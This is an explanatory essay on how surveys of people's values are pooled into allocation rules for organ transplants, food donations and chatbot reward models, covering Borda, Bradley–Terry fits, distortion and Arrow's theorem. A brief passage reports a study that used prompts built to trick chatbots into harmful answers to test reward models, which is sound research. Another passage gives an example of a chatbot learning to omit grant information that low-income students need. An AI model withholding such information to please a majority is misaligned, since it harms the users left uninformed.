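Participants first compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program fitted weights to each person's answers. Anyone who wanted to could then write an explicit rule by assigning points to each feature. The researchers showed participants how the fitted model and the explicit rule would decide some examples, and each participant chose the one that represented their views better. This gave people a chance to notice when a model misrepresented their views, which the kidney survey did not offer.

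For every new donation, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. Lee and colleagues chose Borda partly because it works well even when the models only roughly estimate what people want. The dispatcher sees the top recommendations with their Borda scores, the features that make them stand out, and their average rank within each group of participants, which shows whether volunteers and recipient organisations disagree. The dispatcher then makes the final choice.

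When run on past donations, the algorithm sent more food to organisations in greater need than the human dispatchers had, without longer journeys overall. Participants also considered the process fair. However, the researchers found that how a model is built may influence the beliefs people express, so a person's approval of their model doesn't show that it only records views they already held. According to Lee's website, Food Rescue Hero now uses the algorithm.

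This process takes a lot of time, and only 15 of the 23 people who started completed every individual session. They were volunteers, and all but one were white. Although the method gives each participant more influence, it left out the people with the most at stake, those who eat the food. They usually don't know how it reaches them, and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf.

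### Asking about outcomes instead of recipients

The kidney survey, the OPTN exercises and WeBuildAI all ask people, in some form, who should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends. People ultimately want a transplant system to produce good results, such as longer lives and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Working out which patients to choose to get those results is a technical problem, and people who compare two patients have to guess at the solution.

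For example, a very sick patient may live only a short time after a heart transplant, while a healthier one might have gained many years, so giving each heart to the sickest patient may do less to save lives than it seems to. The kidney simulations are another example, because respondents could not have learned from comparing any two patients that their choices would mostly affect people with type-O blood.

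OPTN's kidney committee has also used a tool based on outcomes. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a simulator that models a year of allocation in about 15 seconds, down from over six hours. The researchers simulated 50,000 policies and built a website where committee members could explore the trade-offs and look for a policy whose results they liked, without first agreeing on weights for patients' attributes.

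Zilberstein and colleagues instead learn weights for the outcomes and use a computer to search for the policy. Their respondents compared two imaginary heart-transplant systems, each described by six outcomes. In one comparison, option B offered more years of life gained per donor (10.4 versus 9.7) and a higher one-year survival rate for patients still waiting (67.4% versus 53.5%), but it gave transplants to a smaller share of patients from disadvantaged communities (57.2% versus 62.6%). Respondents could choose either option or say that the choice was too close to call.

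The method assumes that a person values a system by a weighted sum of its results, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Each answer rules out some possible weights. For example, suppose there are only two results, life years and survival, with weights w and 1 − w. System A scores 0.8 for life years and 0.4 for survival, so it is worth 0.4 + 0.4w. System B scores 0.5 and 0.8, so it is worth 0.8 − 0.3w. Someone who prefers B must have a w below about 0.57, and the next question can divide the remaining range again.

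With six results, the algorithm asks up to 30 questions of this kind. If the range is still too wide, it switches to a slower procedure, which is guaranteed to find the weights to a chosen accuracy if the answers are consistent. In simulations with inconsistent answers, the method's error was 30% lower than that of a rival that needed about as many questions. With real respondents, the method needed 40 questions on average.

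Each respondent then answered ten more questions as a test. The learned weights predicted 76% of these answers, or 80% excluding those that respondents found too close to call. Language models that were also given respondents' written explanations did no better. Among the 13 people who wrote explanations, the best language model result was 79.2%, against 82.3% for the weighted sum. The difference is only about four answers out of 130, so it shows that the simpler weighted sum is adequate but not that it is better.

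Finally, the researchers averaged the respondents' weights and trained a policy on records from the first three months of 2019 to maximise the resulting score. They tested it on the rest of that year. The table compares the trained policy with the current rule, with a simple policy that gives each heart to whoever would gain the most years, and with the best possible result if all donor and patient arrivals had been known in advance.

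| Result | Average weight | Current rule | Most years gained | Survey-based policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival while waiting | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
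| Transplant rate, biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per donor | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score relative to perfect foresight | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The survey accounts for little of the large rise from 0.66 to 0.95. Maximising years gained, which requires no survey, already achieves 0.92. The survey-based policy also does better than the current rule on every result except distance, so it would score higher under almost any set of weights unless distance counted for a great deal.

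The weights make more difference to the choice between the two new policies. Compared with maximising years gained, the survey-based policy yields about 0.1 fewer years per donor but raises the transplant rate by 5.4 points for disadvantaged communities and by 3.3 points for hard-to-match patients. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile is a question of values, which the survey helps to answer.

Only 26 people finished the survey, though. The researchers recruited them through academic communities, and 14 had doctorates. Another 22 gave up after about eight questions on average. Those who finished disagreed considerably. The average weight on transplants for hard-to-match patients was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have cared about this much more than the rest, which the average alone doesn't show.

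The survey also asked respondents to consider much larger differences than the policies produced. Survival on the waiting list varied by 14 points in the sample question but by only 0.3 points between the policies in the table, so the second-largest weight had almost no effect on how the policies compared. The years gained are predictions from a statistical model, and the policy would look worse if that model were wrong about who benefits from a transplant.

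### The case for comparing patients

Some moral reasons concern how a system treats a particular person, and these are hard to express as an overall result. If OPTN promised former donors priority, breaking the promise wrongs them even if average survival improves. None of the six results in the heart study would measure this. The researchers could add a seventh, but they would have to know that the promise mattered, and people are more likely to mention a promise when thinking about a former donor than when looking at survival rates.

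Respondents may also care about how a policy achieves its results. A policy that maximises years of life tends to favour younger patients, who usually have more years to gain. Someone who chose the option with more years in the heart survey might object on learning this, just as someone who chose the younger kidney patient might object on learning about blood types, because each kind of question leaves out information that the other includes.

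Comparisons between patients are also easier for both respondents and designers. The kidney respondents read three facts about each patient and took about 15 seconds per pair on average, while the heart respondents had to weigh six statistics at once. Designers can build a rule based on patients' attributes without using a simulator to predict its long-term effects, though it would be wise to use one.

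A composite score is easier to explain to the people it affects. A hospital can tell a patient that someone else was more urgent or harder to match, and the patient can check the numbers. The heart policy uses a neural network to adjust each patient's predicted benefit, which makes a particular decision much harder to explain.

Designers could combine the two approaches. They could ask about outcomes to settle trade-offs such as distance against survival, where individual cases show little about the overall effect. They could ask about patients to find out which attributes the system may use and which promises it must keep, and then search only among policies within those limits. Before adopting a policy, they could show respondents some of the individual decisions it would produce and ask whether they still accept the policy.

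## What happens to disagreement when answers are pooled into one score?

The kidney survey produced one score for each patient profile, although respondents were divided on several of the pairs. The Bradley–Terry model suits questions where every option has a true score and answers differ only because of error. If respondents disagree about what is fair, fitting the model is in effect holding a vote, and we can work out which voting rule is being used.

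### The voting rule inside the score

In Freedman and colleagues' example of three imaginary patients, the fitted scores predict the result for each pair slightly wrong, but they predict each patient's total wins correctly (135 for a, 95 for b and 70 for c).

This is no coincidence. The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the observed answers most probable. At the best fit, no small change to option i's score can improve matters, and setting the derivative to zero gives

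W_i = n × (the sum of p_i/(p_i + p_j) over all other options j),

where W_i is the number of comparisons that option i won and n is the number of respondents for each pair. Now imagine a newcomer with score p that faces every option on the list. The higher p is, the more comparisons it should win. If its score equals option i's, it should win as often as i does, plus half of its comparisons with i itself. So an option with more wins must have a higher score. Ranking options by their total wins is the Borda rule, and the fitted scores always produce the same ranking.

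Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for reward models trained on answers from people with different values. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 article on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The result requires that each option can have any score and that respondents compare all pairs equally often. The kidney survey met both conditions. A model that scores options by a weighted sum of their features, like the one for self-driving cars, does not meet the first.

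Suppose that 60 of 100 respondents rank three divisions A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0. Adding up these wins gives 120 for A, 140 for B and 40 for C, so the model gives B the highest score, although most respondents prefer A to B.

Halpern and colleagues note that chatbot developers often replace the answers for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting a model. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many others they beat by a majority, and it can change the winner. Under Copeland, A comes first because it beats both other options. For Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, Borda chose option C, but Copeland gives a three-way tie because each option beats one other.

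Borda tends to choose options that many people find acceptable, such as B in the example, which is nobody's last choice. Critics say that it favours bland options over ones that some people love and others hate. Borda also rewards misreporting. If the 60 supporters of A pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B, and A would win. Designers can't decide which rule they ought to use if they don't realise that they have already chosen one.

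### What a choice leaves out

Vote counts don't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. In this field's proofs, each respondent has a utility for each option, a number that measures how good that person thinks the option is. In a survey of impartial judges, utility would measure how strongly a judge favours a division.

Halpern and colleagues compare an option that gives everyone a benefit of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Suppose the respondents are the recipients, like the organisations in the food-donation project, and each chooses the option that benefits them more. The table adds two other populations that would produce the same answers.

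| Benefits under X | Benefits under Y | Choices, X–Y | Higher Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for everyone | 3 for half, 1 for half | 50–50 | X |
| 3 for half, 1 for half | 2 for everyone | 50–50 | Y |
| 2 for everyone | 2 for everyone | 50–50 | neither |

In the first row, the half who would get 3 under Y choose Y and the others choose X. In the last row, nobody has a reason to prefer X or Y, so people choose at random. The total benefit is the same throughout, so a utilitarian would not mind which division the system picked. Someone who cares about balance would prefer the even division, because for each pair of people, one from each half, the Nash product is 2 × 2 = 4 under the even division and 3 × 1 = 3 under the uneven one. If each person answers only one question, the data cannot show which row describes the population, however many people respond.

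Pooled answers often don't show which option has the stronger total support once strength of preference is counted. Suppose 60 of 100 people lean towards A and would choose it 82% of the time, while the other 40 would choose B 98% of the time. A then gets 0.60 × 0.82 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 50% of the choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of someone's odds of choosing one option over the other measures how strongly they prefer it. This logarithm is 1.52 for each person who leans towards A and 3.89 for each supporter of B, so B leads by 0.65 per person on average, even though the survey shows a tie.

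Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by their average utility using only comparisons from unidentified people, even with unlimited comparisons. Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so a model trained on users' choices learns to leave it out. Low-income students then miss information they may need to afford college, while the other users avoid only a small annoyance.

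A fitted score can also go wrong by disagreeing with both the majority and the average. In the example of the three divisions, suppose the 60 people value A at 1.0, B at 0.5 and C at 0, while the other 40 hardly care and value B at 0.5, C at 0.45 and A at 0.4. The majority prefers A to B, and A's average value is 0.76 against B's 0.50. But the fitted score puts B first because it also counts comparisons with C, and all 100 people rank B above C while only 60 rank A above C.

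Pooling can work well, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted scores rank options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and a mild further condition holds. This assumption about deviations is plausible for careless errors but much less so for fairness judgements, where people may agree about one patient and disagree sharply about another.

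### Asking each person twice

Designers can see whether people's answers to different questions are related only if each person answers more than one. Suppose that, out of 100 respondents, half would choose the younger of two otherwise similar patients, and half would choose a patient with children over one without. If each person answers only one of the questions, designers learn only that opinion on each is evenly split. If everyone answers both, designers might find two camps, with 50 people favouring young patients and parents and 50 favouring older patients and those without children, or they might find 25 people with each of the four combinations of answers.

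People in these two populations would feel differently about a choice between a young parent and an old person without children. Everyone in the first has two reasons for their choice and none against it, while half the people in the second have reasons on both sides and may not mind much who is chosen. Either population could split evenly, but a compromise is more valuable in the first.

According to Halpern and colleagues, recent work shows that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of views. Designers could then maximise the Nash product or any other measure of welfare. Other researchers get similar results by asking people to pick the best of three options. How long someone takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

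The two-comparison proofs assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, an assumption that did not fit half of the people interviewed about kidney patients. Also, if people answer without error, doubling all of someone's weights changes none of their choices, so designers need a convention for comparing how strongly different people feel.

Freedman and colleagues had 28 answers from each respondent, and they lost the information about how each person's answers went together only when they fitted a single set of scores. Anyone who runs such a survey should at least record which answers came from the same person, since this takes little effort.

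### How large the loss can be

If people's choices don't show the total utility of each option, a rule that relies on those choices will sometimes pick the wrong one. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best option's average utility to that of the option the rule picks. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always picks the best option, and a distortion of 3 means that people may get only a third of the utility they could have had.

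Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out this loss for people who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. Utilities run from 0 to 1. Someone who values x at u(x) and y at u(y) chooses x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). The steepness β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. At β = 0 everyone chooses at random, and at very high values people nearly always pick the option they prefer, even when the preference is slight.

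When each person answers one question and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The distortion is at most D² for Borda, and therefore also for an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit. The table gives both for several values of β.

| β | Chance of choosing an option that is better by 0.1 | Loss no rule can rule out (D) | Upper limit for Borda (D²) |
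|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Borda's exact worst case is unknown, but it is always greater than D and grows at least in proportion to β. A randomised rule called maximal lotteries has a worst case of D.

The loss occurs because choices exaggerate weak preferences relative to strong ones. At β = 5, someone who prefers an option by 0.1 chooses it 62% of the time, 12 percentage points above chance. Someone who prefers it by 1.0 feels ten times as strongly but chooses it 99% of the time, only 49 points above chance. Ten people with the weak preference therefore have about two and a half times as much influence as one person with the strong preference, although the total at stake is the same.

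Gölz and colleagues prove the lower bound with a population that exploits this. In a numerical version, 20 of 100 people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80 value the special option at 0 and all the others at 0.1. At β = 5 the special option wins 0.20 × 0.993 + 0.80 × 0.378 = 50% of its comparisons, and comparisons between any two of the others also split evenly. The special option is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others 0.08, but the answers don't distinguish it from the others. If there are many options, any rule will almost certainly pick one of the others, which are worth 40% as much.

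These results show that unstable responses can be useful. If people never wavered, nobody's answers would show how much they cared, and Borda's distortion would be infinite. When people waver because they care little, their answers give some indication of how strongly they feel, and the kidney respondents did waver more on close calls. But the formula holds only if people waver in a particular pattern. Some respondents in the advertising survey got even easy questions wrong, which suggests that real errors fit that pattern less closely.

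The worst case need not be typical. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues whose title calls the standard chatbot method "a decent utilitarian aligner". But Gölz and colleagues find much larger losses when developers keep a chatbot close to its original behaviour, as they usually do. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, two replies get their scores mainly from comparisons with a third, which the chatbot can hardly ever use, so it has to choose between the two using almost irrelevant evidence. A kidney exchange does something similar when it uses scores that depend on all eight profiles to break a tie between two patients.

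### A score that overrules everyone

A model that calculates scores from features can rank an option above one that everybody prefers to it, which Borda never does. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can happen when the scores are weighted sums of the features and the model is fitted with the Bradley–Terry method or one of a broad family of similar methods.

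An example with four invented patients shows this. Of 100 respondents, 80 always choose the patient who would gain more years of life, and 20 always choose the one who has waited longer. The designers fit a Bradley–Terry model in which the logarithm of each patient's score is a weighted sum of years gained and years waited. The last column gives each patient's sum minus patient W's.

| Patient | Years gained | Years waited | Fitted value |
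|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| X | 11 | 5.5 | −0.09 |
| Y | 12 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Z | 30 | 0 | 1.74 |

Patient X would gain more years than W and has waited longer, so all 100 respondents choose X. But the model ranks W above X, because its best-fitting weights are +0.03 for each year gained and −0.23 for each year waited, although no respondent counted waiting against anyone.

This is because the patients the majority prefers happen to have waited less. The majority prefers Y to X and Z to Y, both by 80 to 20, but Y would gain only one year more than X, while Z would gain 18 years more than Y. A single weight on years gained can't match both results. The differences in waiting time are more even, so the model fits most of the majority's choices by penalising waiting. It therefore mispredicts the choice between W and X, but that is one comparison out of six, and the two patients are so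 similar that correcting the error would make the other predictions worse.

The designers in this example could spot the negative weight and forbid it, but they could not do that in a reward model with thousands of unnamed features. A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that for polynomials of any fixed degree, the fit reverses a unanimous preference on some set of options. They prove a similar result for small neural networks. Their polynomial counterexamples get larger as the degree d rises, using d(d + 1) + 2 options, which is four for a weighted sum (d = 1) and 32 for d = 5.

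Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that complete agreement is rare in a large survey. They are more concerned with chatbots trained on a few written principles, where each principle counts as a voter and unanimity is common. But their result matters for surveys too, because a method that can overrule 100 people out of 100 can presumably also overrule 95 out of 100.

One remedy is to choose the comparisons carefully. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a weighted sum respects unanimity if the differences between the compared options are equal in size and spread evenly in all directions. A real survey can only approximate this. The kidney survey came fairly close by using every combination of age, drinking and health, so that no attribute could serve as a proxy for another. Another remedy is to change the fitting method. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*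 (2026) proposes an algorithm for weighted sums that violated unanimity less often than the Bradley–Terry fit on both synthetic and real data.

Designers can also fit a model to each person before combining anything. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a rule that averages people's weights. In the four-patient example, 80 people put a positive weight on years gained and 20 put a positive weight on years waited, so both averages are positive and X beats W. The food-donation project's method, which ranked the options with each person's model and then applied Borda, would also have put X first.

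### Near-copies on the answer list

In the example of the three divisions, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40 if C had not been on the list. Suppose that C is the same as B except that one avocado goes to waste. Everybody prefers B to C, so including C gives B 100 extra wins, while A gains only 60. Whoever writes the list can therefore help an option by adding a slightly worse copy of it.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that adding a near-duplicate answer can substantially change the scores from a standard Bradley–Terry fit. They want a method whose scores barely change when this happens. This matters for chatbots because a language model that writes the candidate replies may produce one answer in a dozen wordings and another only once, regardless of which answer people prefer.

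The proposed solution is to weight each option by the share of all possible options that are closer to it than to any other option on the list. Near-copies then split the weight that one of them would have received alone. In a test where language models both wrote answers to a single prompt and rated them, adding near-copies changed the standard scores considerably more than the weighted ones. The test involved no human judgements, so it supports the mathematics but doesn't show that people would prefer the results.

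Designers still have to decide what counts as close and which options are possible. Suppose a survey lists divisions that give Jones 6, 8, 9 or 12 grapefruit. If any number from 0 to 12 is possible, the division that gives him 6 gets 58% of the weight, because it is the closest listed division to every number below 7. If only numbers from 6 to 12 are possible, it gets 17%.

When respondents pick one answer from a list, as Yaari and Bar-Hillel's did, similar answers can divide support between them. In the first tastes question, the most popular answer was to give Jones all 12 grapefruit, but a slim majority chose eight or nine, which differ by one grapefruit. If nine had not been on the list, many who chose it might well have chosen eight and put that answer in the lead. Before concluding that respondents are split on a case, designers should check whether the leading answers are really different.

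### Keeping the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. In one version of their method, each option has an average score μ and a spread σ, and they assume that people choose a over b with probability Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(σ_a² + σ_b²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread suggests that something missing from the data, such as who was answering, affects how people judge that option.

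The researchers tested the idea on chatbot replies from a public data set. Raters had chosen the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the model's training data did not show which standard they had used. The model's average scores accounted for 89% of the variation when the researchers trained it on the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77% for harmlessness alone and only 53% for the mixture, a drop that revealed the two standards in the data.

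The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply above a safe one in 25% of cases. A second version of their method, which estimates a probability for each of several possible scores, did so in 32% of cases when the researchers ranked replies by average score, and in 13% when they used a score near the bottom of each reply's range. This model recognised helpful replies to harmless prompts with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

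That caution makes sense for chatbots, since a safe reply is usually available. It would be harder to defend in a kidney exchange, where ranking patients by the bottom of their range would count against anyone people disagree about. A 50–50 split between two options also doesn't determine their spreads, because the formula gives both options the same average and fits equally well whatever the spreads are. The estimated spreads therefore depend on comparisons with other options and on the assumed shape of the distribution.

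A later method keeps several complete sets of scores. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a weighted collection of scoring models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of options, the weighted share of models that score one option higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the three divisions, two models would be enough, one weighted 60% that ranks them A, B, C and one weighted 40% that ranks them B, C, A. Each model is internally consistent, and together they reproduce all three results.

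Matching every percentage exactly can be computationally infeasible, but the researchers prove that a fairly small collection of models can come close. To see why, suppose designers could pick k respondents at random and copy each one's judgements perfectly. For any pair, the expected squared error in the share would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 respondents, that is 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points, regardless of population size. The researchers also prove that designers can remove models that represent extreme views without losing much accuracy.

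In their experiments, the collections matched raters' disagreements better than the best possible single score. This is a rather weak comparison, because they treated a single score as predicting that everyone prefers the higher-scoring option. When raters split 60–40 on a pair, that prediction is off by at least 40 points. A Bradley–Terry model that reports probabilities could do better and would be a more informative comparison.

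The method works without a record of who gave which answer. But different populations can produce the same percentages, so the models may not represent real groups of people. If designers do have that record, they can use the approach of Wojtowicz and colleagues, who calculate how well a proposed rule would serve each person by that person's own standards. The designers can then look for the rule with the highest total among those that don't leave any person or group too badly off. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply this to people's actual preferences about kidneys, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems, again assuming that utilities are weighted sums.

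A reward model that keeps the spread of opinion can help a chatbot in ways it can't help a kidney exchange. The chatbot can show a user several answers, or pick the one that suits the user's stated views. When a young heavy drinker and an old person who hardly drinks need the same kidney, a well-calibrated collection of models will predict that about 60% of people favour the younger patient and 40% the older, but the exchange must still give the kidney to one of them.

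## Which answer should win when judgements stay split?

When two patients need the same kidney, the choice of voting rule hardly matters, because majority vote, the Borda rule and instant-runoff voting all pick the patient whom more respondents favour. The rules can pick different winners when there are three or more options, as there are when dividing a shipment of fruit.

In the first tastes question from Yaari and Bar-Hillel, Jones loves grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith likes both equally. Of the respondents, 35% gave Jones all 12 grapefruit, 24% gave Jones nine, 28% gave eight and 4% gave six, with all the other fruit going to Smith. The remaining 9% split both fruits equally, and leaving them out at first is simplest.

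### Three winners from one set of answers

Plurality, which picks the option with the most first choices, gives Jones all 12 grapefruit. But 56% of respondents wanted him to have eight, nine or six, and any of them might have preferred another of those compromises to 12. Respondents could name only their favourite, so using any other rule means guessing how they would rank the rest.

If people rank divisions by how close they are to their favourite, someone who chose eight would put nine second, six third and 12 last. Someone who chose nine would put eight second and be indifferent between six and 12, which are both three grapefruit away. The table shows the percentage of all respondents who would prefer each division under this assumption.

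| Grapefruit for Jones | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 12 | 56 | 35 |
| 9 or 8 | 59 | 32 |
| 9 or 6 | 87 | 4 |
| 8 or 12 | 56 | 35 |
| 8 or 6 | 87 | 4 |
| 12 or 6 | 35 | 32 |

Nine beats every other division head to head, so it is the Condorcet winner, although only 24% put it first. If each indifferent person counts as half a win for both sides, nine also wins under Borda, with 202 points to 175 for eight, 117 for 12 and 52 for six. Nine is also the median number of grapefruit that respondents chose.

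Instant-runoff voting picks eight. Six drops out first, and the 4% who chose it move to eight. Nine then has the fewest first-choice votes, so it drops out and its supporters also move to eight. Eight then beats 12 by 56 to 35.

The Condorcet result depends less on the assumption about rankings than the Borda result does. Nine is the Condorcet winner as long as opinion is single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The Borda result also depends on how people rank options on opposite sides of their favourite. If everyone who chose eight would rather have six than nine, eight wins under Borda by 175 to 174.

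Opinion may not even be single-peaked. Giving Jones 12 grapefruit produces the largest total benefit, and giving him eight produces equal benefits, but giving him nine does neither. Someone who chose 12 to maximize the total might rank eight second because it equalizes benefits. If 14 of the 35 percentage points of support for 12 came from such people, eight would beat nine by 46% to 45%.

In the second tastes question, where Smith will pay only $0.20 a pound, first choices don't even settle which of the two most popular divisions more respondents prefer. Of the respondents, 47% gave Jones all 12 grapefruit and 28% gave him eight. Another 13% gave him six or four, and would presumably prefer eight to 12, so 47% favour 12 and 41% favour eight. The other 12%, about a dozen people, split both fruits equally. If more than three-quarters of them prefer eight to 12, so does a majority of all respondents.

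It's hard to guess whether the equal splitters would prefer eight or 12, and the survey includes no data on this. Eight leaves a smaller gap between the two men's benefits, but 12 gives each man 12 pieces of fruit, which might appeal to someone who likes equal shares. The missing data didn't matter in the first question, since nine would beat both 12 and eight even if all the equal splitters opposed it. A survey meant to guide decisions should collect full rankings, or at least second choices.

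### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Full rankings may also fail to produce a winner. Suppose that in the first tastes question everyone who chose 12 prefers eight to nine, and everyone who chose nine prefers 12 to eight. The rest prefer eight to nine and nine to 12. Then 12 beats eight by 59 to 32, eight beats nine by 67 to 24, and nine beats 12 by 56 to 35. This is a majority cycle, so whichever of the three divisions the system picks, a majority would prefer one of the others. The first choices in this example match the percentages Yaari and Bar-Hillel reported, so those percentages can't rule out a cycle.

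The economist Kenneth Arrow published the first version of his impossibility theorem in 1950. In its standard form, it concerns rules that take a ranking of three or more options from each of a finite number of people and produce a group ranking, which may contain ties but no cycles. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks x above y, the group ranks x above y.
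- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks those two options.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

Comparing options two at a time by majority vote meets all four conditions, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Borda always produces a ranking but breaks the third condition, so adding a slightly worse copy of an option can change the winner.

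One way out is to relax the first condition by assuming that opinion is single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, and the number of voters is odd, majority comparisons never form a cycle and the median favourite beats every other option. The cycle in the fruit example arose only because the supporters of 12 ranked eight above nine. Quantities such as grapefruit, doses or years of priority often lie on a natural line. Black's result is little help in comparing kidney patients who differ in age, drinking and general health, because they do not lie on such a line.

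Surveys can also relax the assumption that the rule has only rankings to work with, by asking respondents to rate how strongly they prefer each answer. If the ratings mean the same thing for everybody, adding them up gives a group ranking that meets versions of all four conditions adapted to ratings. But it is hard to make ratings comparable. A respondent who uses all of a ten-point scale has more influence on the total than one who stays between four and six, even if they feel equally strongly.

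### Whom each rule protects

Suppose 100 people, in three groups, rate four policies from 1 to 10, and the ratings are comparable.

| Policy | Group of 60 | Group of 30 | Group of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6.4 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6.8 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.7 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

A majority vote picks A and does nothing for the other 40 people. Borda picks B, which the two larger groups both rank second. The utilitarian rule also picks B, because it has the highest average rating. Both rules protect the group of 30, which is large enough to affect the count, but leave the group of 10 with an option they rate 2.

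The Nash product of all 100 ratings is highest for C. Raising one person's rating from 2 to 4 doubles the product, while raising a rating from 7 to 8 increases it by only a seventh. This gives small groups some protection, but the size of each group still matters. Maximin depends only on the lowest rating for each answer, so it favours D, although 90 people prefer C and the other 10 would lose just one point under C.

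Maximin is very sensitive to unusual respondents because it ignores how many people hold each view. If dissatisfaction is the distance from a person's favourite answer, maximin picks nine grapefruit for Jones in the first tastes question, because that leaves nobody more than three grapefruit from what they wanted. One additional respondent who wanted Jones to have four would change the result to eight.

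The method of Wojtowicz and colleagues is more moderate. It maximises the total rating without letting anyone's rating fall below a minimum. If the minimum is 4, only C and D remain in the table, and C wins because it has the higher average. The researchers show that this amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

They tested it on 2,387 people's comparisons of chatbot replies. The rule with the highest total welfare left some of these people worse off than random choice would have. Setting minimums prevented losses beyond the chosen level, but average welfare fell as the minimums rose, mainly because protecting a small number of people greatly reduced welfare for others. In the kidney data, people disagreed more about how much a factor should matter than about which way it should count, whereas in the Moral Machine data they disagreed about which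 way it should count. This suggests that a compromise may be easier to find over kidneys.

### Do people prefer the sum or the product?

Designers can also apply these formulas to the recipients' benefits instead of the respondents' ratings. To choose a formula for this use, they can ask people which one gives the fairest results. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) did this for the utilitarian sum and the Nash product.

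Online participants in the United States imagined that their local health department wanted views on three proposals, each of which would affect three groups of 33 people. Depending on the version, the proposals would cut the wait for an appointment, the journey to it or its cost, or would lengthen people's lives. Participants had to choose the "best compromise". In one example, a proposal saved each of two groups $101 per visit and the third group $1, while another saved every group $51. The three savings have a larger sum under the first proposal (203 against 153) but a larger product under the second (132,651 against 10,201).

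Some participants also saw charts. One chart showed each proposal's sum as an area, and another showed its product as the volume of a box. The researchers included cases where the two rules agreed, to check that participants understood the task.

| Charts shown | Chose the larger product | Chose the larger sum | Chose the agreed answer when the rules coincided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
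| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Participants clearly preferred the product rule, even when their chart made the larger sum look bigger. Without charts, most did not choose the answer that both rules recommended, so many were probably struggling with the numbers.

The main test was narrower than it looks, because benefits could take only the values 1, 51 and 101. With groups of equal size and no ties, the sum and the product conflict only when one proposal offers 101, 101 and 1 and another offers 51 to everyone. Maximin also picks the second proposal, as would anyone who likes equality. Moore and colleagues found the same pattern with values drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101. In separate comparisons, participants preferred the product to maximin, and they also preferred it to a sum with a penalty for inequality wherever those two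 rules disagreed. But the main test most clearly shows that most people won't leave a third of the population with almost nothing to raise the total by a third.

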